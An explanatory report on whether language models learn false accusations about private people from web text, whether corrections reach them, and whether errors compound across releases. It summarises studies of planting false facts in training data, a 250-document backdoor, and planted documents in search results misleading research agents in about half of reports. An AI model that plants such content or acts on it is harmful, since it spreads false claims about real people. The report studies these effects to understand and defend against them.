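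For this model, 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 short comments. If 4% survive, the attacker has to post about 250,000. That is feasible with automation, but an angry neighbour could not post nearly that many by hand in an evening. However, a preference between car makers is a poor stand-in for an accusation, because the web is full of other text about Citroën and Renault, while there may be almost none about Tilsby to compete with the planted claim.

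### Why the estimates disagree

The number of pages a model needs to learn a claim varied widely between experiments. Gaber and colleagues needed a few hundred, Slocum and colleagues several thousand, and Bordt and Pawelczyk even more. Bordt and Pawelczyk added texts about four invented subjects, reworded thousands of times, to their model's training data. Every 1,000 steps, a program tested the model and adjusted the number of texts to make its recall rise slowly and steadily. By the end, the model had read about 6.5 million tokens on each subject, or 13,000 pages at 500 tokens a page, and answered 25% of questions about the subjects correctly.

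Some of the difference comes from the kind of training. Slocum and colleagues started with a finished model that often had the true answer in its weights already, so the false documents had to override it. Gaber and colleagues trained a model from scratch on facts that no other text contradicted. Tian and Rizoiu needed only 100 bushfire passages, but these made up 1.76% of the training text, so they appeared very close together. Slocum and colleagues needed more documents than Gaber and colleagues even though their model was nearly 200 times larger and should have learned faster, so model size can't explain that difference.

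Tests of belief also differ in difficulty. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest, followed by open questions and then tasks that require using a fact. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals. In direct comparisons, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. But when the researchers used the models' yes-or-no answers to choose a city in a guessing game, the false capital came up only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements.

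In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on documents about 40 false facts and measured its belief in 80 others, which appeared only in its prompt. Its belief score for those 80 rose from 0.08 before training to 0.21 with one document per trained fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. The scores show how readily the model adopts a statement it has just been given, not how well it learned the claims repeated in training. They also depend on strict marking. With 100 documents per trained fact, the model went along with the new facts in 56% of its answers, but half of those didn't count because they cited the prompt as the source.

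For Tilsby, it matters a great deal whether a model responds to the number of pages or to their share of the training text. Bordt and Pawelczyk's figure is about 0.003% of the text for each subject. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, that would be 600,000 pages, so hardly any private person would be at risk if models respond to the share.

Liu and colleagues' results don't fit this. OLMo-7B had been trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens, so the same share would be around 100,000 pages. Yet in Russian, for example, it recalled nearly every fact that appeared in more than 1,000 documents, perhaps with some help from English text. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that their machine-written texts may have been less informative than natural ones. Their program also maintained recall throughout the training run, although only recall at the end matters to a user.

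Graf and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase, regardless of the size of the model or its training set. A backdoor isn't a factual claim, so 250 pages may not be enough to teach a model a false claim about a person. But together with the OLMo-7B results, the experiment suggests that the number of pages repeating a claim predicts whether a model learns it better than their share of the training text does. More training text means longer gaps between mentions, but developers usually train larger models on it, and larger models learn more from each mention.

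### One page, fifty pages and five thousand

Suppose first that the Harnsey article is the only page that accuses Tilsby. A quality filter might score it highly enough for the training data to include it seven times, as in the Olmo 3 team's illustrative schedule. But those seven mentions would be scattered through trillions of tokens, and the effect of each would probably fade before the next could reinforce it. If asked about her, the model would most likely decline to answer or make something up. It might still have learned the claim, since models learn a few facts from very few mentions.

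The 50-page case is the least certain of the three, and much depends on whether the pages are reprints or retellings. If 50 sites reprinted the Harnsey article, duplicate removal might leave only one or two copies, and Tilsby would be little worse off than before. If 50 people retold the story in their own words, most of their pages could stay in. Gaber and colleagues' small models were still on the steep part of the learning curve at that level, and commercial models are far larger. A commercial model might well accuse her in some answers, perhaps with the wrong sum of money, and fail to recall the allegation in others.

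Five thousand pages would mean the story had gone viral, with news reports, forum threads and blog posts all over the web. That is well past the point where accuracy levelled off for Gaber and colleagues, and within the range that Slocum and colleagues needed to override what a finished model had already learned. The pages would also vary a great deal in wording. A large model would very probably state the false accusation when a user asked about her, and might rely on it in a task that only touched on her honesty. If a later release were trained on the same archives, its training data would include the same pages.

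Private individuals are therefore most at risk when thousands of strangers retell a story about them, as when internet users wrongly identify someone as the culprit in a viral video. A model is much less likely to learn a false accusation that one local newspaper printed once, although a search assistant can still find the article. Going viral doesn't give a private person the large body of reliable text that exists about a public figure. If Tilsby's story spread to 5,000 pages, nearly all of them might repeat the accusation, and only a handful might mention the newspaper's correction.

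## Whether corrections and retractions reach the model

When the Harnsey newspaper discovers that Maureen Tilsby stole nothing, its editor can respond in several ways, and each leaves different text on the web for later models to learn from.

The editor can publish a correction stating that the accusation is false and explaining the bank's mistake. The editor can also retract the article, formally withdrawing it with or without an explanation. A retraction such as "We withdraw last week's report about the school holiday fund" contains neither Tilsby's name nor the fact that she is innocent, so a model could learn this sentence perfectly without learning that the accusation against her is false.

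If the newspaper deletes the article, later crawls won't collect it, but older archives keep their copies and the web then has no statement that the story was false. If the newspaper does nothing, people stop writing new pages about the story, but the old ones stay up. Tilsby may well prefer deletion or silence, since a correction repeats her name next to the accusation, but only a correction gives a model something true to learn about the money.

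### From a published correction to a corrected answer

For a correction to change a later release's answers about Tilsby from its weights, someone must publish it, a crawler must save it, the developer's filters must keep it, and the model must learn it, link it to the accusation, and recall it when a user asks about her. If each of these six steps had an independent 80% chance of success, the correction would get through only about a quarter of the time.

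A correction on the newspaper's own site also doesn't change the other pages that repeated the story. It is unclear how long those pages usually take to reflect a newspaper's correction, but Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, measured the delay for retracted scientific papers. They found 1,181 cases in which an English Wikipedia article cited a retracted paper. In 845 cases, an editor had cited the paper before its retraction, or afterwards without a warning in the text, so the article needed repair. The median time to repair was 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years, and AI companies release many models in that time. A third of the 845 citations still had no visible repair when the researchers collected their data in October 2024.

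Wikipedia probably makes corrections faster than most of the web, because volunteers watch its pages and a program called RetractionBot flags citations of retracted papers. The median delay in correcting these citations ranged from 228 days in the physical sciences to 2,720 days in the life sciences. Editors tended to be slower when other scientists had cited the paper often and faster, at least at first, when people had discussed it on Twitter. Corrections may therefore be slow for claims about people whom hardly anybody discusses.

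Editors removed 464 of the citations and added a visible warning to only 103. Removal protects human readers, but it gives a model nothing that contradicts older copies of the page, because the newer copy just omits the false claim.

A correction can reach the next release only if a crawler fetches it before the training data cutoff, and filters may still remove it. Many corrections are only two or three sentences long, and some developers, such as the Olmo 3 team, removed pages that were too short. A correction at the foot of the original article is less likely to be removed for length, because the article makes the page long enough to pass.

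A correction also has to appear in the training data often enough for the model to learn it, and one page is rarely sufficient. Corrections tend to spread less widely than the stories they correct. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, followed almost ten years of online discussion and found that most of the papers had stopped attracting attention by the time they were retracted. If newspaper stories follow the same pattern, a correction will usually appear after most people have lost interest in the story.

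Even a model that has learned both the accusation and the correction has no rule for choosing between them. Because developers shuffle the training text, the model may process the correction long before the accusation, and the correction's later date gives it no priority. The model has to infer from the wording that one text is about the other, which is easier if the correction mentions Tilsby, the holiday fund and the £6,000 than if it apologizes for "an error in last week's edition". However, training on a correction that repeats these details also makes some of the accusing words more probable.

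### Retracted papers as a test case

Retracted scientific papers are the best available substitute for corrected news stories in studying whether corrections reach a model. Journals withdraw the papers formally, and the website Retraction Watch keeps a database of them, so researchers know which claims a model should doubt. The findings apply to private individuals only by analogy.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each paper had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before any of the models' training data ended. The models had no web access, so they could rely only on their weights and the text in the question. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B described 82% of the papers as not retracted, Google's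 Gemma 3 27B 84%, and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%.

The few correct answers were not lucky guesses, because all three models recognized the same 14 retractions, when chance would have produced less than one such agreement. The models' training data probably overlapped, and evidently included information about some retractions that all three learned. But when a model gave detailed reasons for a retraction, they were usually wrong. Gemma, for instance, attributed the retraction of a paper on superconductivity to concerns about reproducibility and fabricated data, but neither appears in the passage that Thelwall quotes from the journal's notice. A model can apparently learn that something was wrong with a piece of work without learning what, and then produce a false and more serious charge.

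Thelwall also ran a control test on 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals. Given the full texts, the models produced 55 false claims of retraction and 48,977 correct denials, an error rate of 0.11%. Given only titles and abstracts, they produced 28 false claims. These results are reassuring, but almost half of the answers to the full-text questions were missing or in an unusable format. One of the false claims included an entire invented retraction notice that accused the researchers of plagiarism.

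The wording of the question may have made the models seem to know less than they did. They were told to answer from the title and abstract, and in many of their denials they noted that this text did not mention a retraction. Three retracted articles had been included in the control set by mistake, with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and when given the full texts, the models got eight of nine answers about them right. Some knowledge of the other retractions may therefore have been in the weights without affecting the answers. Thelwall suggests that models may forget retractions, or store them in a way that a title and abstract seldom lead them to recall. Either would have the same result for someone a model falsely accuses, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

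These retractions should have been among the easiest for models to identify. The papers were among the 250 that had attracted the most attention online, out of more than 56,000 retracted or questioned papers. Thelwall chose them because the models would have had many chances to learn about the retractions. Each paper also had a distinctive title, and the question gave it in full. By contrast, Tilsby may share her name with other people, no database lists the corrections about her, and someone who asks about her is unlikely to mention the detail that would lead a model to the correction. If models missed more than 80% of famous retractions, they will probably miss an even larger share of corrections in local newspapers.

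*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the questions did not mention retraction. The researchers asked ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to judge the quality of 217 retracted or questioned papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The researchers then extracted 61 claims from retracted papers and asked ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were positive. About a dozen of the retractions came too late for the model's training data, far too few to explain the result. Many questions about Tilsby would also not mention a correction. For example, an employer who asks whether she could manage a canteen budget will not think to ask whether a newspaper once corrected a story about her.

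Chatbots are much more likely to wrongly mark a paper as retracted if it has some connection to a retraction. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 experiment by Konradin Metze and colleagues, who gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. The list contained 50 retracted papers by one German researcher, 50 of his sound papers, and 32 papers by other people with the same surname and first initial. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly marked almost 18% of his sound papers and about 4.5% of his namesakes' papers as retracted.

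Thelwall's false alarm rate was about 0.1%, but the control papers had no link to a known retraction. The chatbots in Metze's experiment seem to have associated retraction with a name more strongly than with particular papers. A model trained on a correction about Tilsby might similarly learn to associate her name with a theft without learning that the theft never happened.

### Training on the corrected version

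Tian and Rizoiu studied corrections in their experiment on the Australian bushfires. They corrected the false posts about more than 180 arrested arsonists and trained separate copies of a small model on the corrected versions. These copies were not trained on the false posts, so the comparison shows what might happen if a newspaper fixed its article before any crawler had saved it.

The copies trained on corrected posts asserted arson arrests in three of 36 answers, close to the one of 36 after neutral text and far below the 15 of 36 after the false posts. In each of the three training runs, the false posts led to between two and eight assertions in 12 answers, and neither of the other texts led to more than one. Thirteen of the 15 assertions came in response to questions that didn't mention arson, which made up ten of the 12 questions. Requests for a public briefing produced the claim most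 often, in seven of nine answers.

Training on the corrected posts therefore kept the accusation almost as rare as training on neutral text did, but it was less successful at teaching the facts. Half of the answers after corrected training gave the wrong number of people charged over deliberately lit fires, often 14 instead of 24, about as many as after training on the false posts. By analogy, a model trained on a corrected Harnsey article might describe a bank error but get the sum and year wrong, which Tilsby could tolerate.

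The wording of the posts mattered more than the number in them. Models trained on posts with the inflated number, 183, but accurate wording about charges never asserted that there had been arrests, although 42% of their answers repeated the number. Models trained on the phrase "arrests for arson" learned the accusation even when the number was right. They never described people as charged over alleged deliberate fires, which models trained on the accurate wording did in at least half of their answers. A newspaper that corrects only the figure in a false story may therefore leave the harmful part intact. If the Harnsey paper changed £6,000 to £600 but kept the word "stole", later models would still learn the claim that Tilsby is a thief.

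A correction often comes after a model has learned the false version. The company may then build its next release on the same weights and include the correction in the new training text. Tian and Rizoiu tested a similar case with their false statements about capital cities. In one version, they trained a model on text in which false statements about certain countries replaced the true ones, then trained it further on the truth. When asked directly, the corrected model chose the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons.

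The researchers also used the model's yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cards. With the corrected model, they picked the right card 10.8% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from chance. A model that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same additional training.

Later training had restored the fact without restoring the model's ability to use it. The false capitals came up on only 25 of 825 boards, but the corrected model now answered "true" to yes-or-no questions about half the time, whether or not that was right.

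The damage was much smaller when the false statements appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. Accuracy in the game was then 82.7% after the correction, and the corrected models sometimes did better and sometimes worse than models never trained on false statements. It is hard to tell which version is closer to Tilsby's case, because the web might hold both the accusation and the correction, but with perhaps a thousand copies of the accusation for each correction.

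The experiments were small, and none of the claims concerned a real person. The bushfire posts all concern one family of claims, each condition had only three training runs, and the results on later correction come from a single small model. In the main experiments on capitals, which used small Qwen models, false documents made up 21% to 35% of the training text, a far higher share than any subject has in a web archive. When the researchers corrected Llama and Gemma models, even those that had learned nothing false got worse at the game, so additional training can itself do harm.

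The results are still a good reason to test a correction by asking the model both whether the claim is true and for advice that depends on it. A model may correctly answer "no" when a user asks whether Tilsby stole the money, but still advise a school against making her treasurer.

### News updates and acquittals

No published study seems to have tested whether models learn newspaper corrections, or how they describe people whom a court has acquitted or exonerated. The closest evidence concerns outdated news. When 22 media organizations, including the German international broadcaster DW, checked AI assistants' answers about the news, one answer named Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general after Mark Rutte had taken over. Thousands of articles must have reported that change, while far fewer would report a correction about a school cook.

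If the police had charged Tilsby with theft and a court had acquitted her, the article about the charge would still be accurate, so the newspaper would have nothing to correct. A model could learn about the charge, but it could learn about the acquittal only if somebody had reported it.

A model would also have to connect the verdict to the right person. Court opinions that overrule earlier cases present a similar problem, and *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) describes a test on 236 of them. The models received the text of each opinion and had to name the case it overruled. They did badly. Their errors included naming one overruled case but missing others, choosing a case the opinion only mentioned, and giving one that didn't exist. Newer models may well do better. But a report of a successful appeal also names several people, such as witnesses, other defendants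 and the real culprit, and a model that confuses them could attribute one person's exoneration to another.

### Whether search solves the problem

Much of this would matter less if AI systems looked people up instead of relying on their weights. A search can find a correction within hours of publication, without any new training. For example, ChatGPT stopped giving its false answer about Arve Hjalmar Holmen once it began searching the web for people's names.

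Evaluations of legal research tools also suggest that retrieval helps. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which tools with retrieval made things up on 17% to 33% of queries. In another evaluation, general-purpose models did so on at least 58%. The queries were not necessarily comparable, but the gap is large. Retrieval did not eliminate the errors, though some makers of the specialized tools had advertised them as free of hallucinations.

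Retrieval sometimes fails because the system doesn't search. In January 2026, a few hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, ChatGPT told the magazine Wired that this had not happened. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so the search probably explains the different answer. Searches take time and money, so an automated step decides whether each question needs one, and companies don't disclose how. If this step wrongly treats Tilsby as a subject that the weights cover well enough, the user gets the old accusation without the correction.

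When the system does search, it may find an uncorrected copy of the story. In an earlier Tow Center test, reported in CJR's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*, the tools often sent readers to syndicated or copied versions of articles. The Harnsey paper can correct its own page, but it can't correct a copy that another site posted in the week after the story ran.

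Retrieval tools also often fail to flag that a source they have found was retracted. Hammer (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. The questions asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether the journal had retracted it, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools designed for researchers did not answer all five correctly for any paper, possibly because their databases are not updated regularly. Depending on the tool, between two and eight of the 15 papers appeared in overviews without a warning that they had been retracted.

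The marking was strict. For example, an answer that called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. The tests also date from summer 2025, and all the general-purpose tools have had newer models since. But these papers had formal retraction notices that a search could find, and most were among the most cited retracted papers in the world.

The hardest case is a search that returns a false page along with accurate ones. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* using research agents, which plan a series of searches, take notes on the results and write a report. For each of 100 research tasks, they devised a false conclusion, had a model write documents that supported it, and added these to the agents' search results. No report adopted the false conclusion without these documents. When the results included just one, an average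 of 54.7% of reports did, across six combinations of agent software and model.

Additional documents made little difference, and the average never rose above 61%. The documents' position in the search results also hardly mattered. Their style mattered more. Documents written like scientific papers misled 61% of the reports, compared with 44% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. A single document misled Google's Gemini Deep Research less often, at 27%, but the rate rose to 54% with three.

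Five models with web access, including the three that ran the agents, had checked every document beforehand and classified it as misleading. In the middle of a long task, however, the agents' models accepted documents they had rejected when asked to check them. A document that was there from the start misled the agent in 40.5% of reports, while one that arrived just before the final write-up did so in 85.5%. When the document came early, the agent presumably had more chances to find something that contradicted it.

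Zhu and colleagues tried two defences, an instruction to verify important claims and a second agent that checked the finished report. Without either, one of the agent systems adopted the false conclusion in 60% to 76% of its reports. With both, it did so in 15% to 62%, depending on the model. For one model, the two together worked slightly worse than either alone, perhaps because the checking agent searched the same contaminated results and also relied on them.

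The 54.7% figure does not give the chance that an assistant would repeat a false story about Tilsby. The researchers wrote their documents to be persuasive and made sure that the agents could find them, and the topics were research questions, not people. They also did not supply a matching correction, which a search for Tilsby might find next to the accusation. Still, unlike in training, a single page can be enough to mislead a system that reads it while composing an answer, especially if few other pages mention the person.

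Search also makes assistants less likely to decline to answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests leading chatbots on false news claims. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions in August 2024. In August 2025, when they could search the web, they declined none and repeated the false claims 35% of the time. A refusal may hide useful information about a public figure, but "I have no reliable information about this person" is often the best available answer about a private individual, and an assistant that finds one uncorrected page no longer gives it.

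Finally, searching the web doesn't change a model's weights. When Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found Gemini models repeating false claims, Google replied that the charity had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers. Google said the same claims were "consistently debunked" on the Gemini website. But other businesses build products through such developer channels, and not all of them will pay for a search with every question. If a tenant-screening service asks a model about Maureen Tilsby with search switched off, the answer depends on what the model learned in training, even if every copy of the story on the web now carries a correction.

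## Whether errors compound from one model release to the next

A false claim about Maureen Tilsby could persist in release after release without getting worse. Compounding would mean each release helps spread the claim or leads to firmer wording of it in later releases.

The argument for compounding is that one release's false answers become training text for the next. If a release outputs the false claim that Tilsby stole £6,000, some users publish the answer, or the company uses the model's output as training text. The next release is then trained on these new copies as well as the old newspaper article, and corrections appear more slowly than new copies. It therefore outputs the claim more often, more people publish it, and the cycle repeats.

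A false claim could grow from one model release to the next, but whether it does depends on how much new text about the person each release adds. For an ordinary person, that may be close to none.

### How often a model states the claim

Chatbots have falsely accused several real people. How often a release repeats such a claim matters, because a release that accuses Tilsby in 3% of its answers gives users far fewer chances to spread the claim than one that accuses her in 60%. The rate depends largely on how many pages repeat the claim, and post-training can lower it, for example by teaching the model to refuse questions about private individuals.

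### People publish some of the answers

Invented references in scientific papers are among the easiest published model errors to count, because researchers can check whether a cited work exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. A small share of references matched no known work even before chatbots came into wide use, often because of formatting errors, so the researchers counted only the increase since then. They estimated that papers in four large collections would contain 146,932 invented references in 2025.

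Moderators and journals caught only a minority of the invented references. About 79% of those in papers submitted to arXiv, a site for research that mostly hasn't been peer reviewed, got past its moderators. Zhao and colleagues tracked papers from bioRxiv, a similar site for biology, that were later published in journals, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

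Answers about private people probably reach the web much less often than invented references do. Researchers ask for references to publish them, while someone who asks a chatbot about a job applicant will usually keep the answer private. The invented references also tended to credit researchers who were already prominent. If other published errors follow the same pattern, well-known people will attract more of them than private people will. The count covers only published references, so it is unclear how many of them later models learned.

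Published answers often hedge, and *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) tested whether this makes them harmless. Four models wrote short articles about 12 facts, such as where NASA held a briefing in 2015. Two writers using the same model worked through five rounds, always with a bundle of source texts in which the false version outnumbered the true one by three to one. From the third round, the bundle included the writers' own articles from the previous round in one version of the experiment, and more outside texts in their place in the other.

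In the final round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when the writers reused earlier articles, compared with 85 of 96 when they didn't, an increase of 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.1 to 13.5). The number of articles that endorsed the claim fell from 22 to 14, although that could be chance. One article about the NASA briefing, which took place in Washington, reported that "most community posts place the event in Houston". By analogy, an article saying that accounts differ on whether Tilsby took the money doesn't quite accuse her, but it gives the next model her name, the fund and the theft.

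The evidence for this effect is not very strong. Six of the seven additional articles came from a single model, Kimi-K2.6, and false claims were already so common in the experiment that there was little room for an increase. The models' weights stayed the same, so the result applies to writing from sources, not to retraining.

Liu also replaced the false detail in some of the reused articles with vaguer wording. The next articles stated the false claim without rejecting it about as often as before, presumably because the outside texts still contained it. Removing the false detail from model-written pages about Tilsby might therefore achieve little while the original accusation remains online.

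### Search assistants cite model-written pages

A model-written page can influence answers before any later model trains on it, because search assistants may find it. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They could read 19,154 of the cited pages, and a detection program classified about 16% of these as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true figures may be higher, since the program missed nearly a third of the articles when tested on sites known for AI-written text.

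About 97% of the AI-generated pages were outside the 25 websites the assistants cited most. That is a bad sign for private individuals, because an assistant answering a question about Tilsby is more likely to cite an obscure site than Wikipedia or a government page. But Allaham and Diakopoulos did not ask about private people or check whether the AI-generated pages were false.

The best-known model-written source is Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025 with 885,279 entries. *What did Elon change?* (2025) reports that a smaller share of Grokipedia's sources were reliable than of English Wikipedia's, and that it relied more on user-generated content. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in more than 263,000 answers to 13.6 million prompts, or about 2%, according to figures from the search analytics company Ahrefs reported by the news site Storyboard18. English Wikipedia received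 around 2.9 million citations.

Grokipedia could also preserve errors that Wikipedia's editors have since removed. Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* compares 10,000 pairs of pages on the same subjects and describes most Grokipedia pages as similar in meaning to their Wikipedia counterparts. If a model wrote a Grokipedia entry from an old version of a Wikipedia article, a later correction to the article would not automatically change the entry.

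However, search companies can quickly reduce a source's influence. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* reports that Grokipedia began to fall in Google's search results after a peak in January, and that one analyst saw similar declines in Google's AI answers and in ChatGPT. Lower visibility does not change what a model has already learned from the source. Tilsby would not have an encyclopedia entry anyway, so Grokipedia matters here mainly as evidence that AI systems cite other AI systems' text on a large scale.

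### Reused archives keep old claims alive

The next release can learn an old claim even if no new pages repeat it, because developers combine web archives that go back many years. Ten successive releases could all train on the same Harnsey article. The false claim would persist but not compound, since each release would learn it from the same page and duplicate removal would discard most repeated copies.

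The closest real example is the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy". *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) reconstructs its history. The term arose when the digitization of two papers from the 1950s joined words from neighbouring columns. Decades later, it appeared in two Iranian papers, apparently through a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

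Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. Two early models, GPT-2 and BERT, did not produce the term. GPT-3 produced it consistently, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still did years later. The researchers concluded from public information about the models' training data that the error most likely came from Common Crawl.

The case of "vegetative electron microscopy" is good evidence that one specific error can last through several releases and appear in the models of two companies, but it is weaker evidence that errors compound. The researchers call the error "preserved and reinforced", but they don't report whether the term became more probable from one release to the next. Their prompts also contained the text around the original error, which is a much stronger cue than a question like "Who is Maureen Tilsby?". As with a false claim about a private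 person, the web probably contained hardly any text that contradicted the term. By April 2025 it had appeared in 22 papers and in news articles about the investigations into them, so exposing the error also created new copies of it.

### What a release inherits from an earlier model

If a company trains an earlier model further, the new release starts with whatever the old weights contain. Tian and Rizoiu tested this on a Llama model and a Gemma model that had learned false statements about capital cities. After more training on fresh text that left out the countries concerned, the models still gave the false capital in 11 of 12 and 12 of 12 test sentences. After training on true statements instead, both gave the true capital in all 12, and neither reverted during a longer round of training on unrelated text. Each model was run only once, but the results suggest that a new release is much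 more likely to repeat an inherited false claim if its added training data omits the subject than if the data corrects the claim.

In another of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, false answers about some countries became more common during training that never mentioned those countries, so a model can repeat a false claim more often without seeing new copies of it. But the additional text consisted of geography statements about other countries, and the model may just have become more likely to answer with the name of a city.

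Decisions that depend on an inherited claim can also stay wrong after the claim's details change. About a quarter of the way through training on the false bushfire posts, 22 of the models' 48 replies gave the false figure of 183 people charged over deliberately lit fires. By the end, only three did, but wrong decisions based on the number had risen from 78 to 86 out of 96. Many replies had changed from 183 to 133, still far above the true figure of 24. Errors also rose from 55 to 68 during training on neutral text, so the false posts were not the only cause.

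Developers can train a new model on answers that an older one wrote, as the Olmo 3 team did for part of its training. The new model could learn any false claim in those answers. *HalluScore* found that related models fail on many of the same questions, but similar training data could explain that instead. No published experiment seems to have followed one false claim about a person from an older model's answers into a newer model.

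Such a claim would also have to appear in the older models' answers. Developers mostly ask those models for solved mathematics problems, code and explanations, none of which involve Maureen Tilsby. She is more likely to appear when a developer has a model reword web pages, because the Harnsey article may be one of those pages. Five rewordings would give the next release six versions of the accusation, and a model probably learns more from varied wordings than from identical copies. However, the number of versions would grow only once unless developers kept the rewordings and had a model reword those too.

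### Loss of quality and the survival of one claim

Researchers have also studied what happens when models train repeatedly on text that earlier models wrote. This work mainly measures loss of quality, and quality can decline even as a particular false claim disappears.

The main finding, summarized in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), is that models gradually lose information about the real data when each trains only on the previous model's output. This is called model collapse, and it happens partly because of sampling. Suppose a model mentions a rare fact in one of every 1,000 texts it writes, and the next model trains on 1,000 of those texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case neither the next model nor any later one can learn it from its training data.

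*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained five generations of models on medical reports. Each later generation started from the same pretrained weights and learned only from reports that the previous one had written, and the medical content became less varied. An accusation against a school cook is very rare in web text, so a closed loop like this would be more likely to lose it than to strengthen it.

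The outcome might be different for a story that had gone viral. If 5,000 pages accused Tilsby and only a handful carried the correction, the same process could remove the correction because it was rare and leave the accusation. Nobody seems to have tested this.

In practice, developers train on human-written text as well as model-written text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* summarizes experiments in which keeping all the earlier data and adding the new text to it prevented collapse. But the earlier data include the newspaper's false article about Tilsby, so developers who keep old human-written text to protect the quality of their models also keep the accusations in it.

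General measures of quality don't show what happens to a single claim. *SIGMA* (2026) measures how much a model's outputs narrow as it trains on mixtures of real and model-written text. *SynthSentry* (2026), a study of detecting model-written training data, notes that fluency and factual accuracy can diverge in models trained on such data. A later release might therefore write about Tilsby as fluently as earlier ones, and neither its fluency nor the range of its outputs would show whether it was more likely to call her a thief.

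### Whether corrections keep pace

Corrections of newspaper stories can be slow and rare, and a model may not learn them even when they are in its training data. But copies of an accusation won't necessarily keep increasing faster than corrections, because people may stop publishing new ones.

People and models can also repeat a correction, as Copilot and Perplexity did with the news that an AI system had wrongly accused Martin Bernklau. In Liu's experiment, reusing earlier articles had no clear effect on accuracy. The number of articles that explicitly rejected the false claim rose from 15 to 18, while the number that adopted the correct account fell from 25 to 22, and both changes could be due to chance.

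Corrections are most likely to fall behind when many people repeat an accusation and few hear that it was false.

### An illustrative model

A simple formula shows how these quantities interact. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its values for a claim about a real person. Let M be the number of pages in a release's training data that carry the false claim. The number for the next release is

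M′ = (1 − d)M + g·p(M)

where d is the share of those pages lost from one release to the next, p(M) is the chance that the model asserts the claim when somebody asks about the person, and g is the number of new pages that would appear if it always did.

Suppose 200 pages in a model's training data falsely accuse Tilsby, a private individual. With each release, 10% of those pages drop out, and the model repeats the accusation in 30% of its answers about Tilsby. If people publish 50 of these answers as new pages before the next release, the training data lose 20 accusing pages and gain 15, so the count falls to 195. If people publish 100, the data gain 30 and the count rises to 210. The false claim can therefore fade or spread, depending on how many of the model's answers people publish.

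Even when a claim is growing, its page count has an upper limit. The count, M, stops changing when losses, dM, equal gains, g·p(M). Because the probability p can't exceed 1, the count can't settle above g/d. With a 10% loss, that limit is 500 pages if g is 50 and 1,000 if g is 100.

Repetition also makes a model more likely to assert a claim, so p rises with M. An invented curve, p(M) = M²/(M² + 300²), illustrates the effect. It is close to zero for a few pages, about 0.3 for 200 and 0.5 for 300. If d is 0.1 and g is 100, a claim on fewer than 100 pages dies out, while a claim on more than 100 moves towards 900. A claim that starts on 200 pages takes 16 releases to pass 500. If g is 50, losses always exceed gains, so the claim dies out however many pages it starts on.

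For most private people, g must be tiny. If 20 people ask about Tilsby between two releases and one of them would publish an accusation, g is 1 and the ceiling is ten pages, which is probably too few for a model to learn the claim reliably. A viral story doesn't necessarily compound either. If it starts on 5,000 pages and g is 100, the training data lose 500 pages and gain at most 100. The story therefore shrinks with each release, although it may persist for a long time.

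The value of d is harder to guess, because developers reuse old archives, so a page can disappear from the web but stay in the training data. If only 1% of pages drop out with each release, the ceiling is 10,000 pages when g is 100. The story on 5,000 pages then grows, because it loses 50 pages and gains almost 100. Reused archives can't compound a claim by themselves, but they make it easier for a small number of new pages to compound it.

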